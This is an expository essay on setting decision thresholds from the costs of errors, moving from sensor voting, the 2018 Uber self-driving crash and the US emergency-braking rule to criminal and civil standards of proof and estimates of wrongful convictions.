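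Burtis and colleagues propose replacing the fixed significance level with a likelihood-ratio test. The decision-maker calculates the required ratio from L and the prior odds, and the resulting significance level varies from problem to problem. US courts have moved some way in this direction. In *Matrixx v. Siracusano*, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a company's argument that statistical significance could define which information is material in an investor class action. But Burtis and colleagues report that other legal contexts still use fixed levels borrowed from academic research as a standard of proof.

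Unlike Fisher's kind of test, a likelihood-ratio test needs a definite alternative to the null. Fisher named none because he thought there were innumerable possible ones. A score of 1.5 is evidence of danger if dangerous systems centre on a score of 2 (a likelihood ratio of 2.7), but evidence of safety if they centre on 4 (a ratio of 0.14). The board therefore has to choose a definite degree of fault, as the radiation surveyors had to choose a discrimination limit, or average over several degrees with weights that people may dispute. Using a fixed level hides this difficulty without removing it.

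### Alarms and automatic shutdowns

Engineers face the same trade-off when they design automatic shutdowns, such as one that stops a chemical process when the pressure rises too far. A false positive is a shutdown when nothing is wrong, called a false trip. Suppose a pressure sensor misses 1% of real emergencies and trips on 1% of normal occasions. An engineer can add more sensors and choose how many must agree before the process shuts down.

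| Rule for tripping | Misses | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors | 0.01% | 2% |
| Both of two sensors | 2% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three sensors | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of missing an emergency and a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the sensors' errors are independent. If either of two sensors can trip the system, it misses an emergency only when both fail, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. But either sensor can also cause a false trip, so the false-trip rate almost doubles, to 1.99%. Requiring both sensors to agree swaps the two rates. If the system instead has three sensors and trips when at least two detect an emergency, it makes an error only when at least two sensors are wrong together. There are three possible pairs, so the rate for each kind of error is about 3 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.03%.

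The two-of-three vote is consistent with the Neyman-Pearson lemma because the third sensor supplies new evidence. When two equally good sensors disagree, their likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so whether to trip depends only on the costs and the base rate. With three sensors, the likelihood ratio is 99 for two alarms and 1/99 for one. If one occasion in a thousand is a real emergency, the two-of-three vote is the best rule for any L between about 10 and about 99,000.

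All these figures assume that the sensors fail independently, but sensors of the same make, on the same pipe and with the same power supply, often do not. Suppose each sensor still misses 1% of emergencies, but in one emergency in a thousand a shared cause, such as a blocked pipe, disables all of them at once. The two-of-three vote then misses about 0.12% of emergencies, four times as many as before. The either-sensor rule misses 0.11%, eleven times as many. Adding a hundred more sensors on the same pipe could not bring either rate below 0.1%. A power surge that trips every sensor would similarly limit how far extra sensors could reduce false trips. The remedy is to add a different kind of sensor, perhaps one that measures temperature.

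*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) proves a similar result for votes whose errors share a common component. To measure the effect with AI judges instead of sensors, Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models, which approved or rejected items such as factual claims and computer programs. Errors in openly available models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6 on the scale of their statistical model. At that correlation, a majority vote of infinitely many judges, each wrong 20% of the time, would still be wrong about 14% of the time. Asking the same language model several times gave almost no benefit.

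Li and Hai then used the costs of the two errors to choose how many approvals to require. Compared with simple majority voting, this cut their measure of loss from 60.25 to 52.50, even when they wrongly assumed the judges were independent. Accounting for the correlations between judges cut it only a little further, to 50.77, so most of the gain for these judges came from taking the costs into account.

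### The Uber crash of 2018

Another way to avoid false trips is to wait briefly and see whether the danger persists. Uber's self-driving unit built such a delay into its test cars. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a second-by-second account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

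The car's radar first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and it discarded the record of her movement each time it changed the label. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay still or move along the next lane. It did not detect that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact.

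At that point the car began what Uber called "action suppression". It held off braking for one second, or about 19 metres of travel, so that the software could check the hazard and look for another path, or the human operator could take over. It did not warn her that the delay had begun. Uber told investigators it had introduced the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason.

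When the one-second wait ended, the design allowed hard braking only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Braking could not, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. In effect, Uber's rule gave no weight to making a crash less severe, although a pedestrian is much more likely to survive a slower impact.

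Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its software was driving. Left on, they would have worked like a second sensor in an either-sensor rule, making misses rarer and false braking more common. Without them, the operator was the only backup. She was a poor one partly because of what the NTSB calls automation complacency. This is a kind of shared failure, since a machine's good record helps make the person meant to catch its mistakes less attentive.

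The delay was one of several failures. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It also found that designing the system not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads. A lower braking threshold would not have helped much in the first four seconds, because the software did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk and did not predict that the pedestrian would enter the car's path. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake hard even if that can only soften the impact, and it left Volvo's safety systems on.

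### The US rule on automatic emergency braking

Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable, because real emergencies are rare. If a car assesses a million situations and ten are emergencies, a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 makes it brake needlessly about 100 times. Each needless stop annoys the driver and may cause a rear-end collision. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports 18 complaints of false braking in certain Freightliner trucks, some of which stopped completely in a traffic lane. Truck drivers have also blamed false braking on overpass shadows.

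The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a safety standard for automatic emergency braking in cars and light trucks in May 2024. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, vehicles must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. They must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a crash with another vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. A manufacturer could meet these requirements more easily by making its cars brake at the slightest sign of an obstacle. To prevent this, the standard also includes tests meant to limit false activations, as Jacob (2026) notes in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*. If no braking threshold lets a car pass both sets of tests, it needs better sensors or software.

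Most manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move that date to 1 September 2031. Jacob points out that the existing deadlines stand unless NHTSA completes a final rule, although the title of the agency's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the extension sound settled.

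NHTSA's stated reason for proposing the extension concerns misses. In its preliminary tests of 2025 models, current systems struggled at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). The agency fears that manufacturers will be unable to certify some vehicles and so unable to sell them. The carmakers' trade association, which sued in January 2025 to block the standard, stresses false positives. It warns that cars built to the present standard would behave unpredictably and erratically, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report.

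The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the delay unnecessary and says it puts road users in further danger (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). NHTSA had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year. If manufacturers could have met the 2029 deadline, and will not improve their brakes until they have to, a two-year delay would result in more than 700 preventable deaths. If they could have met it only with a large increase in false braking, the delay would do less harm. Nobody has published the error curves that would show which is true.

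## Standards of proof in law

Courts set their error threshold in words, as a standard of proof, and the judge or jury decides whether the evidence meets it. They cannot plot an error curve and pick a point on it, because they know less about their error rates than carmakers do about theirs. After a trial, people seldom learn for certain what the defendant did.

### Three standards and the costs they imply

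American courts use three main standards of proof. Most civil cases require a preponderance of the evidence, which English lawyers call the balance of probabilities. The plaintiff wins if her version of the facts is more likely true than not, and the defendant wins if the evidence is evenly balanced. Clear and convincing evidence is a stricter standard for civil cases in which the defendant could lose something more important than money, such as the right to stay in the country. Criminal convictions require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

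Kaplan's formula, run backwards, gives the cost ratio L that each standard implies.

| Standard | Typical use | Illustrative threshold | Implied L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | Money claims between private parties | 50% | 1 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Deportation, commitment to a mental hospital | 75% | 1/3 |
| Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal guilt | 91% | 1/10 |

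Only the 50% is firm. The other two thresholds are common guesses, since courts have avoided fixing a number for either.

An L of 1 suits an ordinary claim for money because the two possible errors are equally harmful. If a court wrongly orders a customer to pay a builder $5,000, the customer loses $5,000, and if it wrongly dismisses the claim, the builder loses the same amount. The two errors are not equally harmful in criminal cases. The best-known judicial attempt to explain why is Justice Harlan's concurrence in In re Winship (1970), a case about a child accused of theft.

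### *In re Winship*

A New York judge found that a 12-year-old boy had stolen $112 from a woman's pocketbook. The judge agreed with the boy's lawyer that the evidence did not prove this beyond reasonable doubt, but state law required only a preponderance of the evidence in juvenile cases. He sent the boy to a training school for 18 months, which could be extended until the boy turned 18. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision in *In re Winship* (1970). It held that the Constitution requires proof beyond reasonable doubt in criminal trials, and also when a state accuses a child of something that would be a crime if an adult did it.

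Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, stressed that a defendant may lose his liberty and will certainly be stigmatized if convicted. He also wrote that the criminal law would lose moral force if people were unsure whether courts were condemning innocent men. Kaplow complains that the Court considered only what the defendant stood to lose. This is fair to most of Brennan's opinion, but not to Justice John Marshall Harlan's concurrence, in which he gave further reasons for the same result.

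Harlan reasoned that a judge or jury can only form a belief about what probably happened, so they will sometimes be wrong. A standard of proof sets how confident they should be before acting on that belief, which affects how often they err in each direction. If criminal courts used the preponderance standard, they would free fewer guilty people but convict far more innocent ones. Harlan concluded that the choice of standard should, "in a rational world", reflect how bad each error is for society. He thought the two errors were about equally bad in a suit for money. In a criminal trial, he thought it "far worse" to convict an innocent man than to free a guilty one, and that the same applied when a child faced confinement away from home.

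This is almost exactly the decision-theoretic argument, and Harlan cited Kaplan's article in a footnote. But he offered no evidence about how much worse a wrongful conviction is than a wrongful acquittal, describing this as a fundamental value judgement of American society. Justice Hugo Black's dissent challenged judges' authority to weigh the two errors for everyone else, rather than the way Harlan weighed them. Black objected that the Constitution nowhere mentions proof beyond reasonable doubt and that judges had no power to add it.

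### The middle standard in *Addington v. Texas*

In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court had to choose a standard of proof for confining someone to a mental hospital indefinitely. Frank Addington's mother had petitioned for his commitment after police arrested him for threatening her. He conceded that he was mentally ill but argued that the state had no substantial basis for calling him dangerous.

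Chief Justice Warren Burger described a standard of proof as a way to divide the risk of error between the two sides. They share the risk about equally under the preponderance standard, while society takes on almost all of it in a criminal trial. He thought equal sharing was unfair to a patient, because a mistake could hurt the patient much more than the state. He also rejected the criminal standard, and settled on clear and convincing evidence.

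Two of his reasons concern the harm each error does. Doctors, relatives and friends keep watching a patient and can get a mistaken commitment corrected, so a false positive does less harm than a wrongful conviction. A false negative is also worse for the individual than a wrongful acquittal, because someone with a debilitating illness who goes untreated is not truly free. Both differences raise L, which lowers the threshold.

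Burger also doubted whether psychiatrists could ever prove dangerousness beyond reasonable doubt. This argument is weaker, because poor evidence does not change L. If wrongly confining a person were ten times as bad as wrongly releasing him, and psychiatrists could never be more than 80% sure, no one should be committed. The difficulty of proof supports a lower standard only if leaving ill people untreated is harmful enough to justify one, so it depends on the earlier argument about relative harm. *Clear but Unconvincing*, a critique of the decision, argues that the Court should have required proof beyond reasonable doubt, that the lower standard damages patients' health and public safety, and that the unreliability of psychiatric opinion is a problem for experts and legislators.

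### Blackstone's ratio and its rivals

Harlan called a wrongful conviction "far worse" than a wrongful acquittal, and lawyers usually follow Blackstone in putting the ratio at ten. If one wrongful conviction is as bad as *n* wrongful acquittals, then L is 1/*n* and the threshold is *n* / (*n* + 1). Volokh (1997) collected many other values of *n* in *n Guilty Men*, a partly comic history of Blackstone's maxim.

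| Who | Guilty people per innocent one | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Trajan, Roman emperor | 1 | 50% |
| Moses Maimonides, 12th century | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| John Fortescue, 1471 | 20 | 95% |
| Matthew Hale, 17th century | 5 | 83% |
| William Blackstone, 1760s | 10 | 91% |
| Benjamin Franklin, 18th century | 100 | 99% |
| Thomas Starkie, 1824 | 99 | 99% |

Each threshold is strictly a minimum. Blackstone's maxim, for example, implies that a wrongful conviction is more than ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. These writers were also not all discussing the same error. Maimonides, Fortescue and Hale had executions in mind, while Blackstone wrote of suffering in general, and a ratio that suits executions may be wrong for fines.

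None of the ratios rests on an estimate of harm. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham compared the people who proposed them to bidders at an auction, each naming a higher number than the last to win public applause. He warned that the bidding would end with a demand for absolute certainty, under which no court could punish anyone. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen likened Blackstone's maxim to giving soldiers bad guns on the grounds that missing ten enemies is better than hitting one friend. He thought that whether it was better to let the guilty men escape depended on what they had been doing.

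American judges have nonetheless kept quoting the maxim, though they disagree about the number. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (Pi, Parisi and Luppi, 2019) collects such statements from the federal courts and the courts of all fifty states. Some judges put the number of guilty people at five, others at ten or ninety-nine, and Volokh found Alabama courts telling juries that a thousand might go unpunished. A juror who was 90% sure of guilt should convict if the ratio is five to one, but acquit under any of the higher ratios.

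Juries seldom hear the ratio. Pi and colleagues report that courts refuse when defence lawyers ask for it to be included in the judge's instructions, as Indiana's Supreme Court did in 1887, although Alabama's judges were evidently more willing. Newman (2019), a federal judge, writes that nobody suggests including such ratios in a jury charge. Pi and colleagues want courts to convert the ratio into a percentage, so that jurors know how certain they must be to convict.

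### The judge's conscience

The American legal historian James Whitman argues in *The Origins of Reasonable Doubt* (2008) that the rule first protected the people who judged the accused, whereas Harlan assumed that it exists to protect the accused. Medieval Christians believed that a judge who condemned a man to death while doubting his guilt committed a mortal sin. English jurors, who swore to their verdicts before God, also feared for their souls. According to the history that Pi and colleagues summarise, they acquitted on any doubt, however far-fetched, and early English trials rarely ended in conviction. By the 1780s English judges were telling jurors that they could safely disregard doubts that were not reasonable, which on this account made it easier to convict.

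Under the threshold formula, a juror who expects damnation for convicting an innocent man, and nothing comparable for freeing a guilty one, has a private L close to zero and a threshold close to 100%. If a judge persuades him that an honest mistake on good evidence is not a sin, the personal cost of a false positive falls, and so does his threshold.

Historians still disagree about whether the phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt" has religious origins and when it was first used. Pi and colleagues call the religious account the prevailing one, but they did no historical research of their own and note that the historian Barbara Shapiro disputes it. Brennan's opinion in *Winship* dated the phrase to 1798, a date other scholars connect with treason trials in Dublin. Later researchers have found it in the Boston Massacre trials of the 1770s, and Gallanis opens his discussion of the rule's history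 with a 1784 trial at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court.

Whitman's history weakens Brennan's appeal to the rule's long acceptance. If eighteenth-century jurors were worried about their own salvation, their use of the phrase "reasonable doubt" is poor evidence that they had weighed the harm to the accused as modern judges do. The history does not refute Harlan, because a rule invented for one purpose can be worth keeping for another.

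### What judges and jurors take the words to mean

Most American appeal courts discourage trial judges from explaining "reasonable doubt" to juries, often because they think explanations only confuse jurors. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), however, Judge Jack Weinstein discussed the standard in numbers. He reasoned that a 95% threshold means preferring to let twenty guilty people go free rather than convict one innocent person, and that a 99% threshold means preferring to let a hundred go free. He also reported a poll of ten judges in his New York district. One would not give a number for reasonable doubt, and the others' answers ranged from 76% to 95%. The lowest figure implies that a wrongful conviction is about three times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and the highest that it is nineteen times as bad. In a survey of 171 judges, which the law professor C. M. A. McCauliff published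 in 1982, the average was about 90%.

Jurors can misunderstand which side bears the burden of proof, as well as how much proof is required. Temple Law describes a 1998 study of people who had served on real juries, 183 of whom had sat in criminal trials. Of these, 56 (31%) apparently believed that once the state had produced some evidence of guilt, the judge's instructions allowed or even required them to convict a defendant who failed to disprove it.

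In 1985 the psychologists Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton tested whether defining the three standards of proof as percentages helps jurors tell them apart. Mock jurors who read verbal definitions reached much the same verdicts under each standard, while those who read percentages were less willing to find against the defendant as the required percentage rose. The results lend some support to Burger's concession in *Addington* that the choice of words might make little difference to lay jurors.

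People may decide differently in a jury room, where they hear one another's doubts, than they say they would in a survey. If every juror kept to a private threshold, a jury that had to be unanimous would convict only when the evidence satisfied its strictest member. Even so, Pi and colleagues are right that a wide spread of thresholds is unfair, because two defendants facing identical evidence that makes guilt 85% likely may get different verdicts depending on who judges them.

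### The guilty who go free

The philosopher Larry Laudan revived Stephen's complaint in a series of works, asking whether the criminal standard does more harm than good. Some guilty people whom courts acquit commit further violent crimes, and Laudan insisted that the harm to their victims be counted.

The earlier threshold of 91% came from assigning 10 units of harm to a wrongful conviction and 1 to a wrongful acquittal. If those figures leave out future crime, and a guilty defendant who goes free will do another 6 units of harm during the years he would have spent in prison, a wrongful acquittal does 7 units of harm in total and the threshold falls to 10/17, or 59%.

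A wrongful conviction can also leave the real criminal, who is violent, at large. That harm counts against convicting only to the extent that an acquittal would have led the police to look again and catch him. If that would have happened half the time, a wrongful conviction does 3 more units of harm, and the threshold rises to 13/20, or 65%, which is still well below 91%.

The size of the effect depends on how often acquitted defendants are guilty and dangerous, which is hard to measure. Dei Vecchi, in *Laudan's Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People*, replies that Laudan gives no adequate argument for his estimates of how often courts err, or for blaming the errors on this standard of proof. Jellema (2025) points out in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* that Laudan also argued that many other American rules, such as those on admitting evidence, make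 acquittal more likely. This makes it harder for Laudan to show that the standard of proof is to blame.

Many people would instead reply to Laudan that the state itself wrongs an innocent prisoner, whereas an acquitted man's next crime is his own act. That is a reason to give wrongful convictions extra weight, but not to ignore future victims. Laudan is right to include those victims in L, but his argument is strongest for crimes that people tend to repeat and does little to justify a lower standard of proof for a one-off fraud.

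Jellema adds that Laudan and Saunders found published proposals that use Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio but yield thresholds from 55% to 95%, because they assign different values to correct verdicts.

### Tribe's case against numbers in court

Laurence Tribe, a Harvard constitutional lawyer, knew the mathematics well and proposed a version of the formula that includes all four outcomes. But in "Trial by Mathematics" (1971), he opposed using such methods in the courtroom. He feared that jurors would give too much weight to numerical evidence and too little to other evidence, such as a witness's behavior under questioning. Bayes' theorem would also require jurors to assign a probability of guilt before hearing the evidence, which fits badly with the presumption of innocence. And if a judge told jurors to convict at a 95% probability of guilt, the state would be announcing that it was willing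 to convict some innocent people.

To address the worry about starting odds, a juror can begin by treating the defendant as no more likely to be guilty than anyone else who could have committed the crime, which in a large town might mean odds of one to many thousands. Experiments can test whether numbers lead jurors to give other evidence too little weight, and the answer may depend on how experts present the numbers.

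Tribe's point about the announcement is more serious, and it resembles Brennan's concern for the moral force of the criminal law. Public confidence in verdicts is valuable in itself, even though refusing to name a threshold does not save any innocent defendant. But an unstated threshold lets every juror apply a different one. A numerical threshold would also be hard to apply, because, as Harlan noted by quoting the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, nobody has found a way to measure the intensity of human belief. A juror told to convict above 91% may not know whether she is 85% or 95% certain. The numbers are more useful to legislators and appeal judges than to jurors, because legislators and appeal judges choose the standard and do not have to estimate their own certainty about a defendant.

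### The prisoner in the yard

In 1979 the law professor Charles Nesson used a story about a prison yard to cast doubt on the idea that a standard of proof is simply a probability, which would mean that the kind of evidence behind it should not matter. In a version with a hundred prisoners, ninety-nine attack a guard while one stands aside. A witness on a distant wall counts the attackers but cannot recognise anyone, and no other evidence survives. The prosecutor picks one of the hundred at random and charges him.

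This prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, which is high enough to convict by the standards of Blackstone, Fortescue and every judge in Weinstein's poll who gave a number. Yet most people think a court should not convict him. Many of them would convict on the word of an eyewitness who left them only 95% sure.

The prison yard and eyewitness cases differ in where the odds of guilt come from. In the yard, the odds of 99 to 1 come entirely from the base rate. The prosecutor has shown nothing that distinguishes this prisoner from the man who stood aside, so the likelihood ratio of the evidence about him in particular is 1. In the eyewitness case, a juror might start from even odds and reach 19 to 1 because the testimony is nineteen times as likely if the defendant did it as if he did not. A DNA match is statistical too, but it resembles the eyewitness's testimony because it is far more likely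 if the defendant left the sample than if he did not.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher argued in 2012 that courts should consider how a rule of evidence affects what people do before any trial. On their account, this is why a court should treat the head count in the yard differently from eyewitness testimony, even though the head count gives a higher probability of guilt. If the accused prisoner had also stood aside, there would have been 98 attackers, and the same reasoning would have made him 98% likely to be guilty. A court that convicts on the head count therefore punishes prisoners for being in the yard and gives none of them a reason to stay out of the attack. Eyewitness testimony does give them a reason, because an eyewitness is much less likely to accuse someone who stood aside.

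This reply explains most of the intuition by pointing to a cost that the simple formula leaves out. But a court that insists on individual evidence lets ninety-nine attackers go to spare one innocent man, while still convicting five innocent people in every hundred eyewitness cases where the probability of guilt is 95%. In practice, courts rarely face such a stark choice. A real attack leaves bruises, bloodstains and prisoners willing to talk, and a prosecutor who offers only a head count invites the suspicion that the other evidence didn't help the case.

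### Comparing explanations

The law professors Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo go further and conclude that jurors do not apply probability thresholds at all. Under their theory of relative plausibility, jurors compare the two sides' explanations. In *Decision Theory, Relative Plausibility and the Criminal Standard of Proof*, Biedermann, Caruso and Kotsoglou illustrate the civil version with a disputed loan. One person says he lent another $500 and never got it back, and the other says he never received the money. The court asks which story better explains the evidence.

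A criminal jury convicts only if the prosecution's explanation is plausible and no plausible explanation is consistent with innocence. If there is a plausible innocent explanation, the jury must acquit, even if it finds the prosecution's explanation more plausible. In the prison yard case, the explanation that the defendant was the one prisoner who stood aside fits the head count as well as the explanation that he joined in, so on a natural reading of the theory the jury should acquit.

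Comparing whole stories also avoids a problem with multiplying probabilities. Suppose a plaintiff must prove that a driver was careless and that the carelessness caused her injury, and each claim is 70% likely and independent of the other. She has proved each claim on the preponderance standard, but the probability that both are true is only 49%. Jurors who compare her whole account with the driver's can still find for her if they prefer hers.

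Dale Nance, another evidence scholar, objects that the theory does not explain how strong a doubt must be to count as reasonable. Saying that it is strong enough when the defence story is "plausible" leaves open how plausible the story must be. Biedermann and colleagues try to reconcile the two sides by treating a finding of plausibility as a decision under uncertainty, with its own possible errors and losses. They conclude that the theories describe different aspects of the same decision. That seems right, and the costs of error still matter. If one juror calls an alibi with a 5% chance of being true plausible and another dismisses it, they disagree about the threshold, even if neither thinks in numbers.

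### Civil cases with unequal costs

According to Hazel's *Asymmetric Error Costs in Civil Law*, American courts regard a wrongful finding of liability as the worse error in many civil disputes, including the termination of parental rights, challenges to patents and, in some states, fraud. The textbook contrast, in which the two kinds of error are equally serious in civil cases but not in criminal ones, is therefore too simple.

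His main example is defamation. In 1960 supporters of Martin Luther King Jr. placed an advertisement in the *New York Times* that misstated some facts about police conduct in Montgomery, Alabama. A city commissioner sued, and a jury awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). A judgment against a truthful or honestly mistaken critic does harm beyond the damages, because it frightens other people into silence. The Court accepted that protecting speech would let more falsehoods go unpunished.

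New York Times v. Sullivan raised the standard of proof in libel suits by public officials to something like clear and convincing evidence. It also required the official to prove that the statement was false, where the newspaper had previously had to prove it true, and that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Appeal judges had to review the facts for themselves.

Hazel argues that courts rely too much on raising the standard, which he considers the least reliable of these tools because jurors struggle to tell one standard from another. Requiring proof of the publisher's state of mind can defeat a claim without jurors having to understand what "clear and convincing" means. Suppose a jury is 90% sure that a statement was false, and thinks it 50% likely that, if so, the publisher knew or was reckless. The probability that the plaintiff has a good claim is then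 45%, so the plaintiff loses even under the preponderance standard.

### Sanctions for future crimes

The usual asymmetry between the two errors may be reversed for preventive sanctions. Many countries allow courts to detain or restrict people because they are likely to offend in future. According to Jellema, various legal systems have not settled what standard of proof such a prediction must meet. A false positive restricts someone who would not have offended, and a false negative leaves free someone who goes on to commit a crime. Some writers think the false negative is worse and therefore favour a low standard.

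The threshold should depend on the sanction as well as the crime. If failing to prevent an assault is four times as bad as needlessly supervising someone for a year, L is 4 and the threshold is 20%. If the sanction is a year in custody, and imposing it needlessly is twice as bad as the assault, L is 1/2 and the threshold is 67%. At a threshold of 20%, four out of five people who only just qualify for supervision would never have committed the assault. None of them could prove this, whereas a wrongly convicted prisoner may eventually be able to identify the real culprit.

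Some legal systems also set how confident the court must be in the risk estimate itself, a requirement Jellema discusses too. Suppose the law permits supervision at a 20% risk, and experts put a man's risk between 10% and 40%, with an average of 25%. To minimise expected cost, the court should order supervision, because the average is above the threshold. But if it requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the risk exceeds 20%, it will refuse. It is then applying a higher threshold than the legislature chose, though nobody has argued that the costs of the two errors justify one.

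## Why a standard of proof does not fix the number of wrong verdicts

DeKay (1996) showed in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* that convicting only above a 91% probability of guilt can produce any ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions. The ratio depends on how well juries distinguish guilty from innocent defendants and on what share of defendants are guilty. Many lawyers have mistakenly treated the criminal standard of proof and Blackstone's ratio as two versions of one rule, assuming that a jury using the 91% threshold will, over many trials, acquit ten guilty people for every innocent person it convicts.

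### One threshold, many ratios

The two bell curves that described braking systems can also describe trials. Suppose the strength of the evidence centres on 0 for innocent defendants and on 2 for guilty ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Suppose also that 800 of 1,000 defendants are guilty. Jurors know this, and they convict when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or odds of more than 10 to 1.

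The odds of guilt before the evidence are 4 to 1, so to convict, the jury needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 10/4, or 2.5. The curves have that ratio at a score of 1 + ½ × ln 2.5, or 1.46. About 29.4% of guilty defendants score below 1.46, so juries wrongly acquit 235 of the 800. About 7.2% of innocent defendants score above it, so juries wrongly convict between 14 and 15 of the 200, or one for about every 16 wrongful acquittals. The other rows follow in the same way.

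| Share of defendants who are guilty | Cutoff | Wrongful acquittals per 1,000 trials | Wrongful convictions per 1,000 trials | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.15 | 280 | 7.9 | 36 |
| 80% | 1.46 | 235 | 14.5 | 16 |
| 95% | 0.68 | 89 | 12.4 | 7 |
| 99% | −0.15 | 16 | 5.6 | 3 |

The ten-to-one ratio holds among defendants whose evidence is exactly at the cutoff. Ten are guilty for each one who is innocent, so a slightly looser standard would convict ten more guilty people for each extra innocent one. Someone who thinks a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal should be indifferent to that exchange. But the totals also include defendants well above or below the cutoff, so the overall ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions need not be ten to one.

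The ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions also depends on the quality of the evidence. If 80% of defendants are guilty, there are 34 wrongful acquittals per wrongful conviction when the curves for innocent and guilty defendants are one standard deviation apart, and 12 when they are four apart. When the evidence is weak, wrongful convictions can outnumber wrongful acquittals. For example, if the curves are one standard deviation apart and 990 of 1,000 defendants are guilty, juries convict nearly all of the ten innocent defendants and acquit only two or three of the guilty ones.

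These figures assume that jurors take the share of guilty defendants into account. If they start every case from even odds, the cutoff stays at 2.15 whatever that share is. The ratio is then about 140 when 80% of defendants are guilty and about 3,500 when 99% are. A rise in the share of guilty defendants therefore lowers the ratio if jurors account for it and raises the ratio if they don't.

A court could still insist on a ten-to-one ratio of errors and adjust its threshold to get it. In the two-standard-deviation model, it would have to convict above 82% when half of the defendants are guilty and above 96% when 99% are. A defendant who is 90% likely to be guilty would be convicted in the first court and acquitted in the second, only because of who else was on trial. DeKay concludes that probability thresholds are sound and that the mistake is wanting a particular ratio of errors. This seems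 right, since the threshold follows from the costs of the errors.

DeKay also defends Justice Harlan, whom Tribe and the *Harvard Law Review* had read as claiming that the criminal standard exists to produce many more wrongful acquittals than wrongful convictions. DeKay points out that Harlan compared the harm of the two errors but set no target ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions.

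### How often courts convict innocent people

Nobody can calculate the real number of wrong verdicts from a model, and court records do not contain it. Justice Antonin Scalia put the error rate of American criminal convictions at 0.027%. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) call this figure silly in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*. It divides the known exonerations, nearly all of them for murder or rape, by all felony convictions, including those for car theft and tax evasion, which hardly anyone re-examines. About 95% of felony convictions come from plea bargains, and few of those receive any review.

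Gross and colleagues studied death sentences because courts and lawyers re-examine them repeatedly. Death sentences are less than 0.1% of American prison sentences, but they accounted for about 12% of known exonerations between 1989 and early 2012.

American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death from 1973 to 2004, and 117 of them, or 1.6%, were exonerated in proceedings that began before the end of 2004. That percentage understates the error rate because many of the prisoners had been on death row for only a year or two. Another 36% had moved from death row to ordinary prison terms, after which the intensive search for mistakes largely stopped and their exoneration rate fell to about an eighth of the rate on death row.

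To correct for this, Gross and colleagues used the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early. At each point after conviction, it calculates the share of prisoners still under threat of execution who are exonerated, then combines these shares into a cumulative rate. If 1% of the remaining prisoners are exonerated in one year and 1% of those left in the next, the cumulative rate is 1.99%, however many others left death row in between. By this method, 4.1% of people sentenced to death would be exonerated if they all stayed under threat of execution for 21.4 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 5.2%.

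The method assumes that prisoners who leave death row for other reasons are as likely to be innocent as those who stay. Gross and colleagues doubt this, because officials who suspect a mistake often commute the sentence. As a check, they recalculated the estimate assuming that executed prisoners would have had no chance of exoneration and resentenced prisoners twice the average chance, and got 4.4%. The doubling is a judgement, and if resentenced prisoners had only the average chance, the same calculation would give about 3.3%. Some exonerated prisoners may be guilty, but the researchers think it is more common for innocent prisoners never to be cleared. They regard 4.1% as conservative and warn that it cannot be reliably applied to other crimes.

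A rate of 4.1% does not show that these juries convicted too readily. If every jury had applied a 91% threshold perfectly, up to 9% of the people they convicted could have been innocent.

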